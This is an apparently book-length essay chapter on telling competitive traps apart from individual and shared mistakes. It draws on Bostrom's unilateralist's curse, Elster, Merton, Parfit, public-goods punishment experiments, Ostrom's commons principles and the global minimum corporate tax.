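A trap can be easier to escape when there are only two rivals, because each can watch the other and respond, which a thousand fish farmers would find difficult. But this requires each to see what the other is doing. Schelling suggests that a person might go unarmed if everyone else did and carry a weapon if they didn't. If the weapons are hidden, nobody knows whether the others are armed, and being secretly armed may even become the better choice whatever others do. He thinks reliable inspections could help even where nobody could enforce a ban, and he wonders whether the same applies to nations with nuclear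 weapons.

### One person out of many

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, where almost none lived in the wild. He expected them to provide a touch of home and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but one person's decision was enough to cause the damage.

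*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that looks a little like a trap. Each of several people can take a step that will affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the step is a good idea vary. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the step is taken.

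Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each person's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly think the step beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people will make this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50% for four people, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty.

The harm becomes more likely as the number of actors grows, but the actors don't converge on the same behavior, since nineteen people can hold back and the twentieth still does the damage. They also don't compete, and Bostrom and colleagues stress that self-interest plays no part in the model. Although having more actors raises the chance that somebody makes a mistake like Austin's release of rabbits, his was still an individual mistake. He could have avoided it alone and, assuming he didn't want the countryside stripped bare, would have been glad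 to.

Better reasoning also helps here, unlike on the lake. A careful person can ask, "If I'm the only one who thinks this is a good idea, how good is it likely to be?" In one version of the model, where the true value is as likely to be good as bad, two people who reason like this should each act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. They don't need to talk to one another. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes the common belief that the curse is a flaw of collective action that afflicts any group of agents. The objection seems right, and a trap is different because fish farmers who reason flawlessly about their own profits still ruin the lake.

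The curse can still get in the way of ending a trap when everyone must consent. It then works in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if everything wept for him, and one giantess refused. The filter pact that needed all thousand signatures has the same weakness. If each owner has one chance in a thousand of wrongly judging the pact to be a bad deal, the chance that somebody refuses is 63%. A majority vote is much safer because one mistaken owner can no longer block the pact alone.

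### Trapped by tomorrow's self

A person acting alone can also seem trapped. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 3 units of pleasure now and does 4 units of damage to health later, and the smoker always counts anything in the future at half its value. Tonight's cigarette is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1, so the smoker lights it. A cigarette tomorrow evening is currently worth (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, because both its pleasure and its damage lie in the future, so the smoker sincerely plans to quit tomorrow. But by tomorrow evening that cigarette will be worth 1, and the smoker will light it too.

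With ten evenings to come, tonight's self values smoking every evening at 1 − 5 = −4 and quitting for good tonight at 0. The best plan is to smoke tonight and never again, worth 1, and the worst is to abstain tonight and smoke on all the later evenings, worth −5. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with the smoker's later selves as the other player.

So the trap needs more than one decision, made from more than one point of view, but these can all belong to one person. This is a real exception to the need for more than one actor if an actor is a human being, but it matters less if an actor is whoever makes a decision. Under that second definition, the thousand managers of a single company also counted as a thousand actors.

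Still, this only partly resembles a competitive trap. Tonight's self can bind later selves without their consent, by throwing the cigarettes away or leaving money with a friend to be forfeited if they smoke, but a fish farmer can't bind a neighbour that way. There is also no selection, since a self who abstains isn't driven out and replaced by one who smokes.

### The same pressure, different harms

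Everyone on the lake does the same thing, but convergence can also involve rivals who respond to the same pressure in quite different ways. One varnish maker might drop the safety test, another might stop training its staff, and a third might buy a cheaper solvent without asking what is in it. All three would save money and lower their prices, and each would raise the risk of a scandal that put buyers off every brand. If the savings and the risks are about equal, the payoffs are the same as if all three had dropped the test.

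A trap therefore requires shared damage. If each shortcut hurt only the company that took it, each company would benefit from dropping its own, and there would be three individual mistakes. Because the damage spreads to all three companies, the shortcuts form a single trap, though an investigator who looked at the companies one by one could easily report three unrelated lapses.

The variety also makes a remedy harder to design. A fine for skipping the test would make the first company start testing again, but its rivals would still save money through their own shortcuts. The first company might then cut its training budget to keep up. A rule that made each company pay for any poisoning it caused would cover all three shortcuts, provided someone could trace the poisoning to the tin it came from.

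### Responsibility for a small share

An owner on the lake might protest that one farm's waste costs each neighbour only a dollar. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning that victim's switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, because no victim can feel the difference a single turn makes.

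Parfit thought that the torturers were obviously still acting wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. On this view, people have to ask both whether their own act will hurt someone and whether it is one of many that together will.

A simpler argument is enough for the fish farmer, since a dollar of damage to each of 999 neighbours far outweighs the $300 saved. Parfit considered it a plain mistake in moral arithmetic to ignore small effects on large numbers of people. The total is the same even when every other farm is polluting, so the last conscientious owner was doing some good until the sale.

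The whaler has a stronger excuse. If other vessels will catch every whale she spares, she would lose her living by stopping and save no whales. She still belongs to a group that is wiping them out, and on Parfit's view that can be enough to make her hunting wrong. But a binding catch limit on the whole fleet would help the whales, so it is probably more useful to ask her to vote for one, help pay for the inspectors and keep to the limit once it is in force.

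## How can one tell a trap from a mistake?

An outsider can often see what people did, but to tell a trap from a mistake, the outsider also needs to find out what they knew and what would have happened to them if they had stopped. For example, a whaler who says that other ships would catch every whale she spared may be describing a trap or making an excuse. A company that says it never knew its varnish was toxic may have made an honest mistake, or it may have known all along.

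### Merton's five sources

The simplest of Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences is ignorance. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster describes a peasant who cuts down the trees on her land for firewood and more cropland. Without the trees, the soil washes away, and she ends up with less farmland than she started with. If she had known about erosion, she could have kept the trees without anyone else's agreement.

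Merton's next source is error, which often means assuming that what worked before will work again. Elster describes a bully who would fit here. He gets his way in every encounter and concludes that bullying works, without noticing that he has fewer encounters because people have begun to avoid him. He too could correct his mistake by himself.

Another source, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting a result so badly that one disregards the action's other effects. Suppose the peasant has heard about erosion but cuts the trees anyway because the winter is cold, then regrets it in the spring. She resembles a fish farmer who turns off his filter, since both put their immediate interest first, but only the fish farmer gains by his own reckoning.

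People may also ignore the consequences of an act because their basic values require it. Merton's example came from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and spent little as a religious duty. This made them rich, and wealth made them less austere. A merchant who saw this happening could have given his fortune away. He couldn't have kept his whole church austere, but nothing in the story suggests that competition forced him to stay rich.

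The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes what people do and so fails to come true. If the polls show a party far ahead, many of its supporters may stay at home, and it may lose. No single voter could have prevented that. But they stayed at home because they misjudged the election, and many would have voted if they had known it was close.

None of the five requires competition. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) reports that some later sociologists accepted or extended the list, while others absorbed it into their own schemes or replaced it with someone else's, and that they rarely referred to one another's changes. Mica includes complexity among the sources, which gives another reason people might not foresee a result. Additions of this kind don't account for traps, because the fish farmers can foresee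 exactly what will happen.

### Harms that people foresee and do not want

In 2015 the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that social scientists had come to overlook foreseen harms by treating "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. Merton's 1936 article was about unanticipated consequences, but in his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used the two words interchangeably, and most of the field followed him. "Unintended" became the standard term, but it still implied that nobody had foreseen the harm.

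Like the varnish makers who dropped the test, a doctor may foresee a harm, such as nausea from a drug, without wanting it, and prescribe the drug anyway because the benefit is worth it. De Zwart calls such results "permitted outcomes". He thinks they are common in politics, where the useful question is often why officials went ahead despite the harm they foresaw.

One of his examples is China's one-child policy. In 2010 the country recorded about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, because many families who could have only one child made sure it was a son. The shortage of girls was unintended, as researchers often say, but the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had anticipated it and that the government had forbidden scholars to study the question. Each family, by contrast, made a decision about one child, and none was in charge of the national ratio.

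De Zwart suggests that people still confuse the two words because the confusion suits both researchers, who get credit for revealing something hidden, and governments, which avoid awkward questions about responsibility. He cites Daniel Ellsberg, who found that advisers had described the likely outcome of the Vietnam War to American presidents in detail. The popular account is that the presidents moved step by step into a quagmire they had not seen.

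People who foresee a harm are not making an ordinary mistake, but they are not necessarily in a trap. The doctor, the Chinese officials and the fish farmers all foresaw a harm they did not want, but only the fish farmers would have done better if they had all stopped together.

### The peasants who caused the floods

Jean-Paul Sartre's *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960) discusses Chinese peasants who cleared trees to make fields. McBride (1991), in *Sartre and Problems in the Philosophy of Ecology*, recounts that they did this for several thousand years, and that the loosened topsoil clogged the great rivers and caused massive floods. Sartre remarks that an enemy who wanted to persecute the people of the plain would have hired mercenaries to strip the mountains, and that the peasants had done this to themselves. For each peasant, felling a tree was a success. Boncardo (2020), in *Happy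 Birthday*, explains that the soil gradually raised the water level in the rivers until floods destroyed the farmers' own crops. Sartre called such reversals counter-finality.

Elster took up the idea in *Logic and Society* (1978), where he distinguished counterfinality from suboptimality. In counterfinality, each person acts on a belief that could be true of any one of them but cannot be true of all. A peasant may believe that clearing a slope will give him a new field and leave the river as it was, and he would be right if only he did it. *Elster, Marx and Methodology* (1989) adds that counterfinality, strictly speaking, requires the people involved to end up worse off, not merely fail to gain. In suboptimality, everyone understands the situation but they still reach a result that is worse for all.

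Elster takes another case of incompatible hopes from Marx. An employer would like to pay her own workers little, because that raises her profits, and would like all other employers to pay well, because their workers are her customers. Any one employer could get both wishes, but they could not all do so at once. In a slump, each employer lays off workers to save money, the workers buy less, and profits fall further. An employer who believes that the layoffs will restore her profits is making the peasants' error. One who sees that the layoffs will lower profits further may still have to lay off workers, because keeping her own staff would do little for total demand.

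The trees fall and the layoffs happen whether or not people understand what they are doing. Elster gave as a reason for treating counterfinality and suboptimality together that they often involve identical behaviour. *Elster, Marx and Methodology* objects that this leaves out how the people involved see their situation. The objection is a good one here, because what people believed helps determine what they will do once they learn the truth.

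Learning the truth does not always have the same effect, though. Elster mentions a version of the peasant's story in which her land erodes only if she and her two neighbours all clear their trees. Suppose each has 10 acres of fields, clearing adds 2 acres, and erosion then takes away 5, leaving each with 7 if all three clear. A peasant who understands this would rather keep her trees and her 10 acres if both neighbours have cleared theirs. She might resent her neighbours, who now have 12 acres each, but she gains by stopping alone.

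Now suppose that a thousand peasants live along a river, and that each one who clears trees adds 2 acres to their own fields but causes flooding that takes 0.005 of an acre from every peasant, including themselves. If they all clear, each again goes from 10 acres to 7. But a peasant who understands the problem and keeps the trees gives up 2 acres to save 0.005. The thousand peasants are in a trap, unlike the three neighbours, even though both groups began with the same mistaken belief and each peasant lost the same amount of land.

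Sartre's example may be neither a trap nor a mistake. If the people who cleared the mountains did not live on the plain, they had no floods to fear and nothing to gain by stopping together. McBride points out that a fuller account would have to include the social organisation of Chinese farming, which Sartre left out.

### Four tests

Four questions separate these cases:

1. Would accurate information alone change the behaviour?
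2. Would an informed actor gain by stopping alone?
3. Would all the actors gain by stopping together?
4. Would a single owner of all the actors choose differently?

For a clear trap, the answers are no, no, yes and yes. Information changes the behaviour in a clear individual mistake, because the actor gains by stopping alone.

People who learn what their behaviour causes usually stop if they would gain by stopping alone and continue if they would not, but there are exceptions. Elster observes that some addicts would never have started if they had known the consequences, yet may choose not to quit once they are hooked. A fish farmer who cares about his neighbours might switch his filter back on at a loss when he learns what the waste does to them. Because habit and kindness also affect how people respond to information, the better test of whether competition is keeping the behaviour going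 is whether an informed actor would gain by stopping alone.

People may also know all the physical facts but be wrong about one another. Elster illustrates this with a stag hunt in which two people get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 1. Each would rather cooperate if the other does. But if each wrongly believes that the other would cheat in any case, both cheat, and each one's cheating reinforces the other's belief. Elster thinks that some corrupt societies may work this way, with people evading taxes and paying bribes because they misjudge how many others would prefer to be honest.

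A person in that society still loses by being the only honest one, so nobody can fix the problem alone. This makes it a trap, but unlike a prisoner's dilemma, it might end if everyone received accurate information and believed that the others had received it too.

Whether everyone would gain by stopping together depends on what they would do instead. Suppose each commuter gets a benefit of 10 from taking the bus and expects 20 from driving, but traffic and fumes reduce the benefit of driving to 14 when everyone drives. The drivers are disappointed but still better off than they were on the bus, so they wouldn't gain by all going back to it. They would gain if the benefit of driving fell to 6. Even at 14, a third arrangement, such as a limit on driving at rush hour, might suit everyone better.

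The imagined single owner should know no more than the real actors do, since the point is to remove only the rivalry. An owner of the whole lake would run the filters, as the earlier calculation showed. But the varnish company that overlooked closed windows would probably have overlooked them even if it had owned all its rivals.

The four questions do not cover whether the public should want the trap to end. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that prices rise, and Elster notes that each does better by breaking the agreement and selling more. Ordinary price competition therefore gets the same four answers as overfishing, even though customers welcome it. The firms know what they are doing to their profits, none would gain by raising its price alone, all would gain by raising prices together, and a single owner of all the firms would raise them.

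### Five cases

| Case, and whose behaviour is in question | Would information change it? | Gain by stopping alone? | Gain by stopping together? | Would a single owner differ? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bounty that breeds pests (the government) | Yes | Yes | Only one actor | No | Individual mistake |
| The hog cycle (farmers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared mistake |
| A lone factory polluting a town (an owner who knows) | No | No | Only one actor, which would lose | No | Harm to outsiders |
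| Overfishing (fishing crews) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Trap |
| Doping (athletes) | No | No | Yes, if the advantages cancel out | Yes | Trap |

In the best-known bounty story, the British in colonial Delhi are supposed to have paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras for the money. When the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders let their snakes go. The story is usually told without a date or a source, so it is safer to treat it as an anecdote than as history, but its logic is sound either way. The breeders know what they are doing, but they are not in a trap, because they are making money and would lose it if they all stopped. The government made the mistake, and it could end the bounty without anyone else's agreement.

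The hog cycle is a real pattern that takes its name from pig farming, and Elster says that shipbuilding has often followed it too. Farmers have to decide a year in advance how many hogs to raise, and they go by the current price. Suppose they raise a thousand hogs for every dollar of that price, and that the price is $300 minus $2 for every thousand hogs on the market. At $100 everything balances, with 100,000 hogs sold. But if the price happens to be $110, farmers raise 110,000 hogs, which brings only $80. They cut back to 80,000, and the price jumps to $140. The year after that they bring 140,000 hogs to market and get $20. (If farmers responded less strongly to the price, the swings would shrink by themselves.)

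Elster calls this the younger sibling syndrome. Each farmer assumes that the others will go on doing what they did last year, as if only he could think ahead. A farmer who expected the others to cut back would raise more hogs when the price was $80 and sell them at $140 a year later. He gains by acting alone, and the more farmers follow him, the smaller the swings become. Once they all expect $100, they raise 100,000 hogs and the price is $100. The mistake is worse because the farmers share it, but none of them has to give up anything to correct it. A single owner would not make the mistake, because he would know how many hogs were coming to market, but he might well raise fewer than 100,000 and overcharge.

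The factory is neither a trap nor a mistake, as long as its owner knows about the smoke and saves money by producing it. The owner is in the same position as the wasp farmer. Cleaning the chimney might pay if the owner also owned every house in the town, but the ownership question is about rivals, and the factory has none. People sometimes blame a factory for harm they are doing to one another. Elster suggests that drivers who suffer from polluted air may take some time to realise that it comes from their own cars, not from a factory.

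Overfishing is the clearest trap of the five, at least when the crews know that the stock is shrinking. Elster lists it with deforestation and overgrazing among the cases in which "even when they are foreseen, the behavior will be the same". This does not quite fit the opening of his chapter, where he limits unintended consequences to those that people do not foresee. By the end of the discussion he has included harms that his opening definition excludes, which supports de Zwart's complaint about the vocabulary.

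Suppose two equally good runners compete for a prize worth 100. A drug guarantees victory over a clean rival but does 20 worth of damage to the runner's health. If both stay clean, each can expect 50. If only one takes the drug, that runner gets 80 and the other gets nothing. If both take it, each can expect 30. Doping is therefore the dominant choice, although both runners would be better off if neither doped. The ownership question is easier to apply to two racehorses. Someone who owned both would collect the prize whichever won, and would lose 40 by drugging them.

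This assumes that the drug helps both runners equally and doesn't change the prize. If spectators paid more to see faster races, and doping raised the prize from 100 to 150, each doped runner could expect 75 − 20 = 55, compared with 50 if both were clean. Then even the runners would have no reason to want a ban. A runner who responds unusually well to the drug might also oppose a ban.

### Traps that somebody designed

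Elster includes students whose teacher "grades on the curve" among those who have to run as fast as they can to stay in the same place. If only the best tenth can get the top mark, each student works harder to overtake the others, and when they all do so, the marks come out much as before, though the students may benefit by learning more. No student can escape this alone, but the teacher can end it by marking each paper on its merits.

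The four questions therefore have different answers for different people. The students are in a trap. The teacher may have made an individual mistake, if she wanted them to learn and instead got anxious effort over footnotes. If she knew about the anxiety and accepted it, it is a permitted outcome. Calling the whole situation a trap excuses the teacher too easily, while someone who calls it a mistake may end up lecturing the students.

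A badly designed rule doesn't always produce a race. In 1996 the Chicago public schools introduced penalties for schools that performed badly. The designers expected teachers to work harder and didn't foresee that some would inflate grades. If a school only had to reach a fixed standard, one school's inflated grades didn't harm another, so the teachers were gaming a rule but weren't trapped by one another. If the penalties had fallen on whichever schools came last, honest schools would have dropped towards the bottom as others inflated their grades, and would have had to choose between inflating their own and being penalized.

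An older example involves no rivalry. Under Roman law, stealing a single horse or ox made a man a cattle thief, but he had to take at least four pigs or ten sheep to qualify. Elster quotes a commentator who expected thefts of three pigs or eight sheep to become "abnormally common" as thieves responded to the rule.

### Races that begin in ignorance

The two runners may start taking the drug believing that it is harmless, and learn years later that it does 20 worth of damage. Taking it is still the dominant choice, so they continue. Their initial ignorance caused none of the harm, because they would have taken it even if they had known.

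If the drug did 60 worth of damage, the discovery would end the doping. A runner who took it against a clean rival could expect 100 − 60 = 40, which is less than the 50 from staying clean. Against a doped rival, a runner who took it could expect to lose 10, and would do better to give up the race. In this example, doping is a mistake that each runner will correct alone if the damage is more than 50, half the value of the prize, and a trap if the damage is less. Nobody could tell which it was by watching the runners while both still thought the drug was safe.

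In a stag hunt, a mistake can lead competitors into a trap that holds them even after they understand the mistake. Suppose two varnish makers use a safe solvent and each make a profit of 4. Both switch to a cheaper solvent, not knowing that it is toxic. Customers fall ill, the whole trade shrinks, and each company's profit drops to 2. Had they known about the danger at the outset, neither would have wanted to switch as long as it expected the other to keep using the safe solvent, because switching alone would have reduced its profit from 4 to 3. Now neither wants to go back alone, because its varnish would cost more than its rival's and its profit would fall to 1.

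### If most real cases are mixed

Before the Canadian cod fishery collapsed, crews raced one another for the remaining fish, and scientists overestimated how many were left. Whether the collapse as a whole was a trap or a mistake therefore has no useful answer. If most real disasters are like this, the distinction is much less helpful for classifying whole events. It still applies to the separate decisions within them, such as a captain's decision to keep fishing or an official's decision about the quota.

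It would help to know how much of the harm would have remained if everyone had been well informed. In a formal model, this is sometimes easy to work out. In the contest among ten overconfident rivals, for example, about a quarter of the spending came from error. But nobody can rerun the cod fishery of the 1980s with better estimates. Better estimates might have led to lower quotas, or the industry might have lobbied just as hard against lower quotas, so any percentages assigned to the trap and the mistake would be guesses.

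Mixed cases also make it harder to assign responsibility, because each kind of failure has its own excuse. People who did harm can say that they did not know, as defenders of the Vietnam presidents said of them, or that they knew but a rival would have done it anyway. Ellsberg could check the first excuse against the advice the presidents had received. Checking the second requires evidence about the competitors. If a varnish maker says it could not afford to keep testing, one would want to know whether its rivals had really stopped, whether buyers had really left the companies that continued, and whether it ever supported a rule that would have bound them all.

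## Do races reach the bottom, and what stops them?

Alexander doubts that such rules can last forever. He thinks competitors eventually give up any standard that weakens them, and that standards survive only where competition hasn't reached them yet.

### The pessimistic case and its critics

This conclusion would follow in a perfectly competitive market, which has many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full information. The price falls to the cost of making one more unit, so a company loses money if it spends extra on anything its customers don't value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, accepts the logic but finds that most of Alexander's examples have turned out much better than it predicts. Poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike.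 In his follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, he argues that competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything of value and value remains.

Imperfect competition leaves competitors slack, meaning room to spend on things that do not help them win. A varnish maker with loyal customers can pay for a safety test that its rivals have dropped. Zvi also suspects that people who give up their slack rarely become more efficient and mostly do it so others will notice, though he admits he has not justified this claim. If he is right, some apparent races are displays of commitment, like staying late at the office with nothing to do.

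His examples prove less than they seem to. Food-safety laws are one reason coffee isn't poisonous, so coffee may be a case where regulation stopped a race to the bottom. He thought most military budgets had settled at a reasonable share of the economy, but world military spending rose by more than 9% in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He also limits his argument to the near term and grants that it would fail against a superhuman AI. Alexander's forecast was about the long run, so the two disagree less than the title suggests.

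The long run can be very long, though. In the earlier example, corner-cutting varnish makers who grew by 10% a year took 99 years to win half the market from careful ones who grew by 5%. If the standard cost so little to meet that the corner-cutters grew by only 5.1%, it would take about 4,800 years. A little enforcement could reverse the process. If a regulator closed one in twenty of the original corner-cutters each year, the group's sales relative to the careful firms' would be multiplied by 0.95 × 1.10/1.05, or about 0.995, each year, so its share would slowly shrink.

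Fierce competition for one thing also doesn't have to destroy everything else. Suppose a varnish company can divide ten units of effort between lowering its price and improving safety. If customers add the two, counting price three times as much as safety, the company does best to put all ten units into price. But if they multiply the two, because a dangerous varnish is worthless to them at any price, the best split is five and five. Harder competition then pushes every company towards five units of safety. Elections may work partly like this, if some voters insist on substance and others on a good show.

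This protects only what somebody with influence insists on. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in the habitat of a rare bird. If neither customers nor workers care enough about the bird to go elsewhere, competition gives the owner no reason to spare it.

Some critics object that the pessimistic models assume complete selfishness, and that a little kindness would change the result. In the lake example, a very small amount would not be enough, because owners keep their filters on only if they value a neighbour's dollar as much as about 30 cents or more of their own money.

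Kindness helps more in Alexander's country of electric shocks than on the lake, since people in that country obey only because they expect everyone else to. Suppose someone says over dinner that the rules are absurd. Her relatives are supposed to kill her, but they love her and privately agree, so they might stop shocking themselves and quietly tell their friends. An owner on the lake could persuade the whole family and still lose money by filtering. A few owners willing to punish polluters at their own expense would help more there.

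### What people do when they can punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would do this. They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the giver lost 0.6 on balance. If all four gave everything, each would finish the round with 32 tokens. If one gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that student would finish with 44 and the others with 24 each.

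Without punishment, cooperation collapsed. By the tenth round the average contribution was 3.2 tokens in groups that stayed together and 1.9 in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round.

The same students played ten rounds in which they saw what each group member had given and could then fine one another. A one-point fine took a tenth of the target's earnings for that round and cost the punisher one token. Larger fines cost the punisher more. Contributions in the last round now averaged 18.2 tokens in the fixed groups and 12.3 in the reshuffled ones.

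A purely selfish player would never pay to punish someone in the last round, or someone they were unlikely to meet again. Students did so in both cases, and fined people more heavily the further their contributions fell below the others' average. Fehr and Gächter cite a model in which even a minority of fair-minded players can enforce full cooperation by punishing free riders. Without punishment, even a majority may fail, because they can respond to a free rider only by no longer contributing themselves.

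In two further sessions, students could see each member's contribution but could not punish anyone, and they gave no more than before.

Cooperation can decay even among people who are nearly fair. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces this decay to a common wish to give somewhat less than others do. If everyone in a group gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 12 tokens in the first round falls to about 4.6 by the tenth.

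Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group with less. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size and whether players could talk. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But the groups' earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Earnings fell because the punishments used up more than the extra contributions brought in.

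The effect varied widely around this average. In a second, more precise wave, punishment cut this measure of earnings by 44% in one setting and raised it by 29% in another. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate. Players also gave 73% without any punishment, which the pessimists have to explain, though many of these games allowed players to talk.

Punishment does not always help, either. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) tested a game in which contributing was wasteful, and players used punishment to keep the contributions going. In the experiment reported in *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015), contributions fell for five rounds and did not recover after players gained the power to punish.

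### Pastures and fishing grounds that survived

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, irrigation channels and fisheries under their own rules, in some cases for centuries. Many economists had thought that such resources needed either private owners or government control.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Neighbours can check this easily, and nobody can evade the rule by buying cows in the spring. A village official collects the fines and keeps half. This avoids a weakness of the laboratory games, where people had to punish at their own expense.

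At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen used to fight over the best spots for their nets. In the 1970s they began listing the spots and drawing lots for them each September. Each boat moves to the next spot every day, so every boat gets a turn at the good ones. The fisherman whose turn it is at a spot will be there at dawn and will notice if someone else has taken it, so the system needs no separate inspectors. The system ended the race for places but did not limit the total catch.

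Ostrom drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for the users in changing those rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets the users organise
- several layers of organisation for larger systems

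In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás compared the principles with 91 later studies and found that the evidence mostly supported them. The long-lived communities Ostrom studied are a selective sample, but she also examined failures, including two other Turkish fisheries where no effective rules emerged. The first principle is the hardest to apply on a large scale. A village can keep strangers off its pasture, but no country can keep another out of the atmosphere or stop it from offering companies a lower tax rate.

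### How far did taxes and environmental standards fall?

Tax competition is one of Alexander's examples, and its effects are clear in corporate tax rates. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, puts the average rate around the world at 40.18% in 1980 and 23.58% in 2025. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which represents mostly rich countries, covers a different set of countries. Their average fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, and was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

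So tax rates fell a long way but stopped well above zero. One likely reason is that many companies cannot easily leave. Suppose a country taxes €100 billion of their profits at 25%. Cutting the rate to 20% would lose it €5 billion unless it attracted €25 billion of new profit. Large multinationals, which can move profits most easily, paid 44.5% of corporate tax in 2023 across 60 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). Corporate tax revenue did not collapse either, and in low-income countries it rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, though it might have risen more without the competition.

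In October 2021, 137 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenues of at least €750 million (Bloomberg Government, *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries' Tax*, 2026). The tax took effect in 2024, and more than 60 countries and territories had adopted it by July 2026, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

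The 15% minimum tax removes the reward for undercutting. Suppose a tax haven charges a company 5% on €100 million of profit. Another country where the company operates can now collect the remaining €10 million. The company pays €15 million either way (leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings), so the haven's low rate no longer attracts it. The haven would do better to charge 15% and collect the €10 million itself, provided enough other countries apply the rule.

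Havens have responded roughly as this predicts. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead estimates that fewer than 10% of its multinationals are leaving (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

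*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares companies just above the revenue threshold with those just below it. Those above it paid higher effective rates and showed little sign of cutting investment or jobs. Reuters reported that the OECD put the tax's first-year revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of all corporate income tax. Olivo (2026) reports in *Pillar 2 Revenue Intake Falls Short Of Predictions, OECD Says* that this was less than the OECD had expected.

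The minimum tax probably did not end the long fall in headline rates, which had stopped by 2020. The OECD has suggested that governments may have been anticipating the tax, according to RegFollower (2024). Negotiations were under way in 2020, but governments did not agree on the tax until late 2021.

The agreement also has a large gap, because a package that 147 countries accepted in January 2026 exempts American multinationals from key parts of the tax (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD to Release Data on Impact of US Global Tax Carve-Out*, 2026). According to the OECD's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, the exemption covers only groups whose home country has adequate minimum taxes of its own, and havens can still charge American companies a local top-up. But a haven that dropped its top-up might now win some of those companies back. Swissinfo reports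 that experts expect Switzerland to raise less than its government had forecast, partly because of the exemption. Speck asks whether governments will compete through tax incentives instead.

Researchers have also looked for a race to the bottom in environmental standards, and the best-known studies do not find one. David Konisky (2007) examined how American states enforced federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. States did react to their competitors, but not in the one-sided way a race to the bottom requires, where states follow competitors that loosen enforcement but not those that tighten it. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries and found that trade could spread higher standards. Companies were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, if it was common in the countries that bought their exports.

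Low compliance costs are part of the explanation. In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and colleagues reported that complying with environmental rules made up only about 2% of total costs in most American industries, which is rarely enough to make a factory move. Federal law also set minimum standards that states legally had to meet. Some states might have adopted stricter rules if they had not feared losing factories, and a study of falling standards would miss that effect.

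### Helmets, ozone and missiles

In 1979, the National Hockey League dealt with the problem Schelling had described by making helmets compulsory for new players. Newcomers could no longer play bareheaded to gain a wider view or a reputation for toughness. Players who already had contracts could choose, and the last one without a helmet, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. The league thus introduced a standard through replacement, the same process that erodes standards under selection. Changing habits also helped, since about 70% of players already wore helmets when the rule was introduced.

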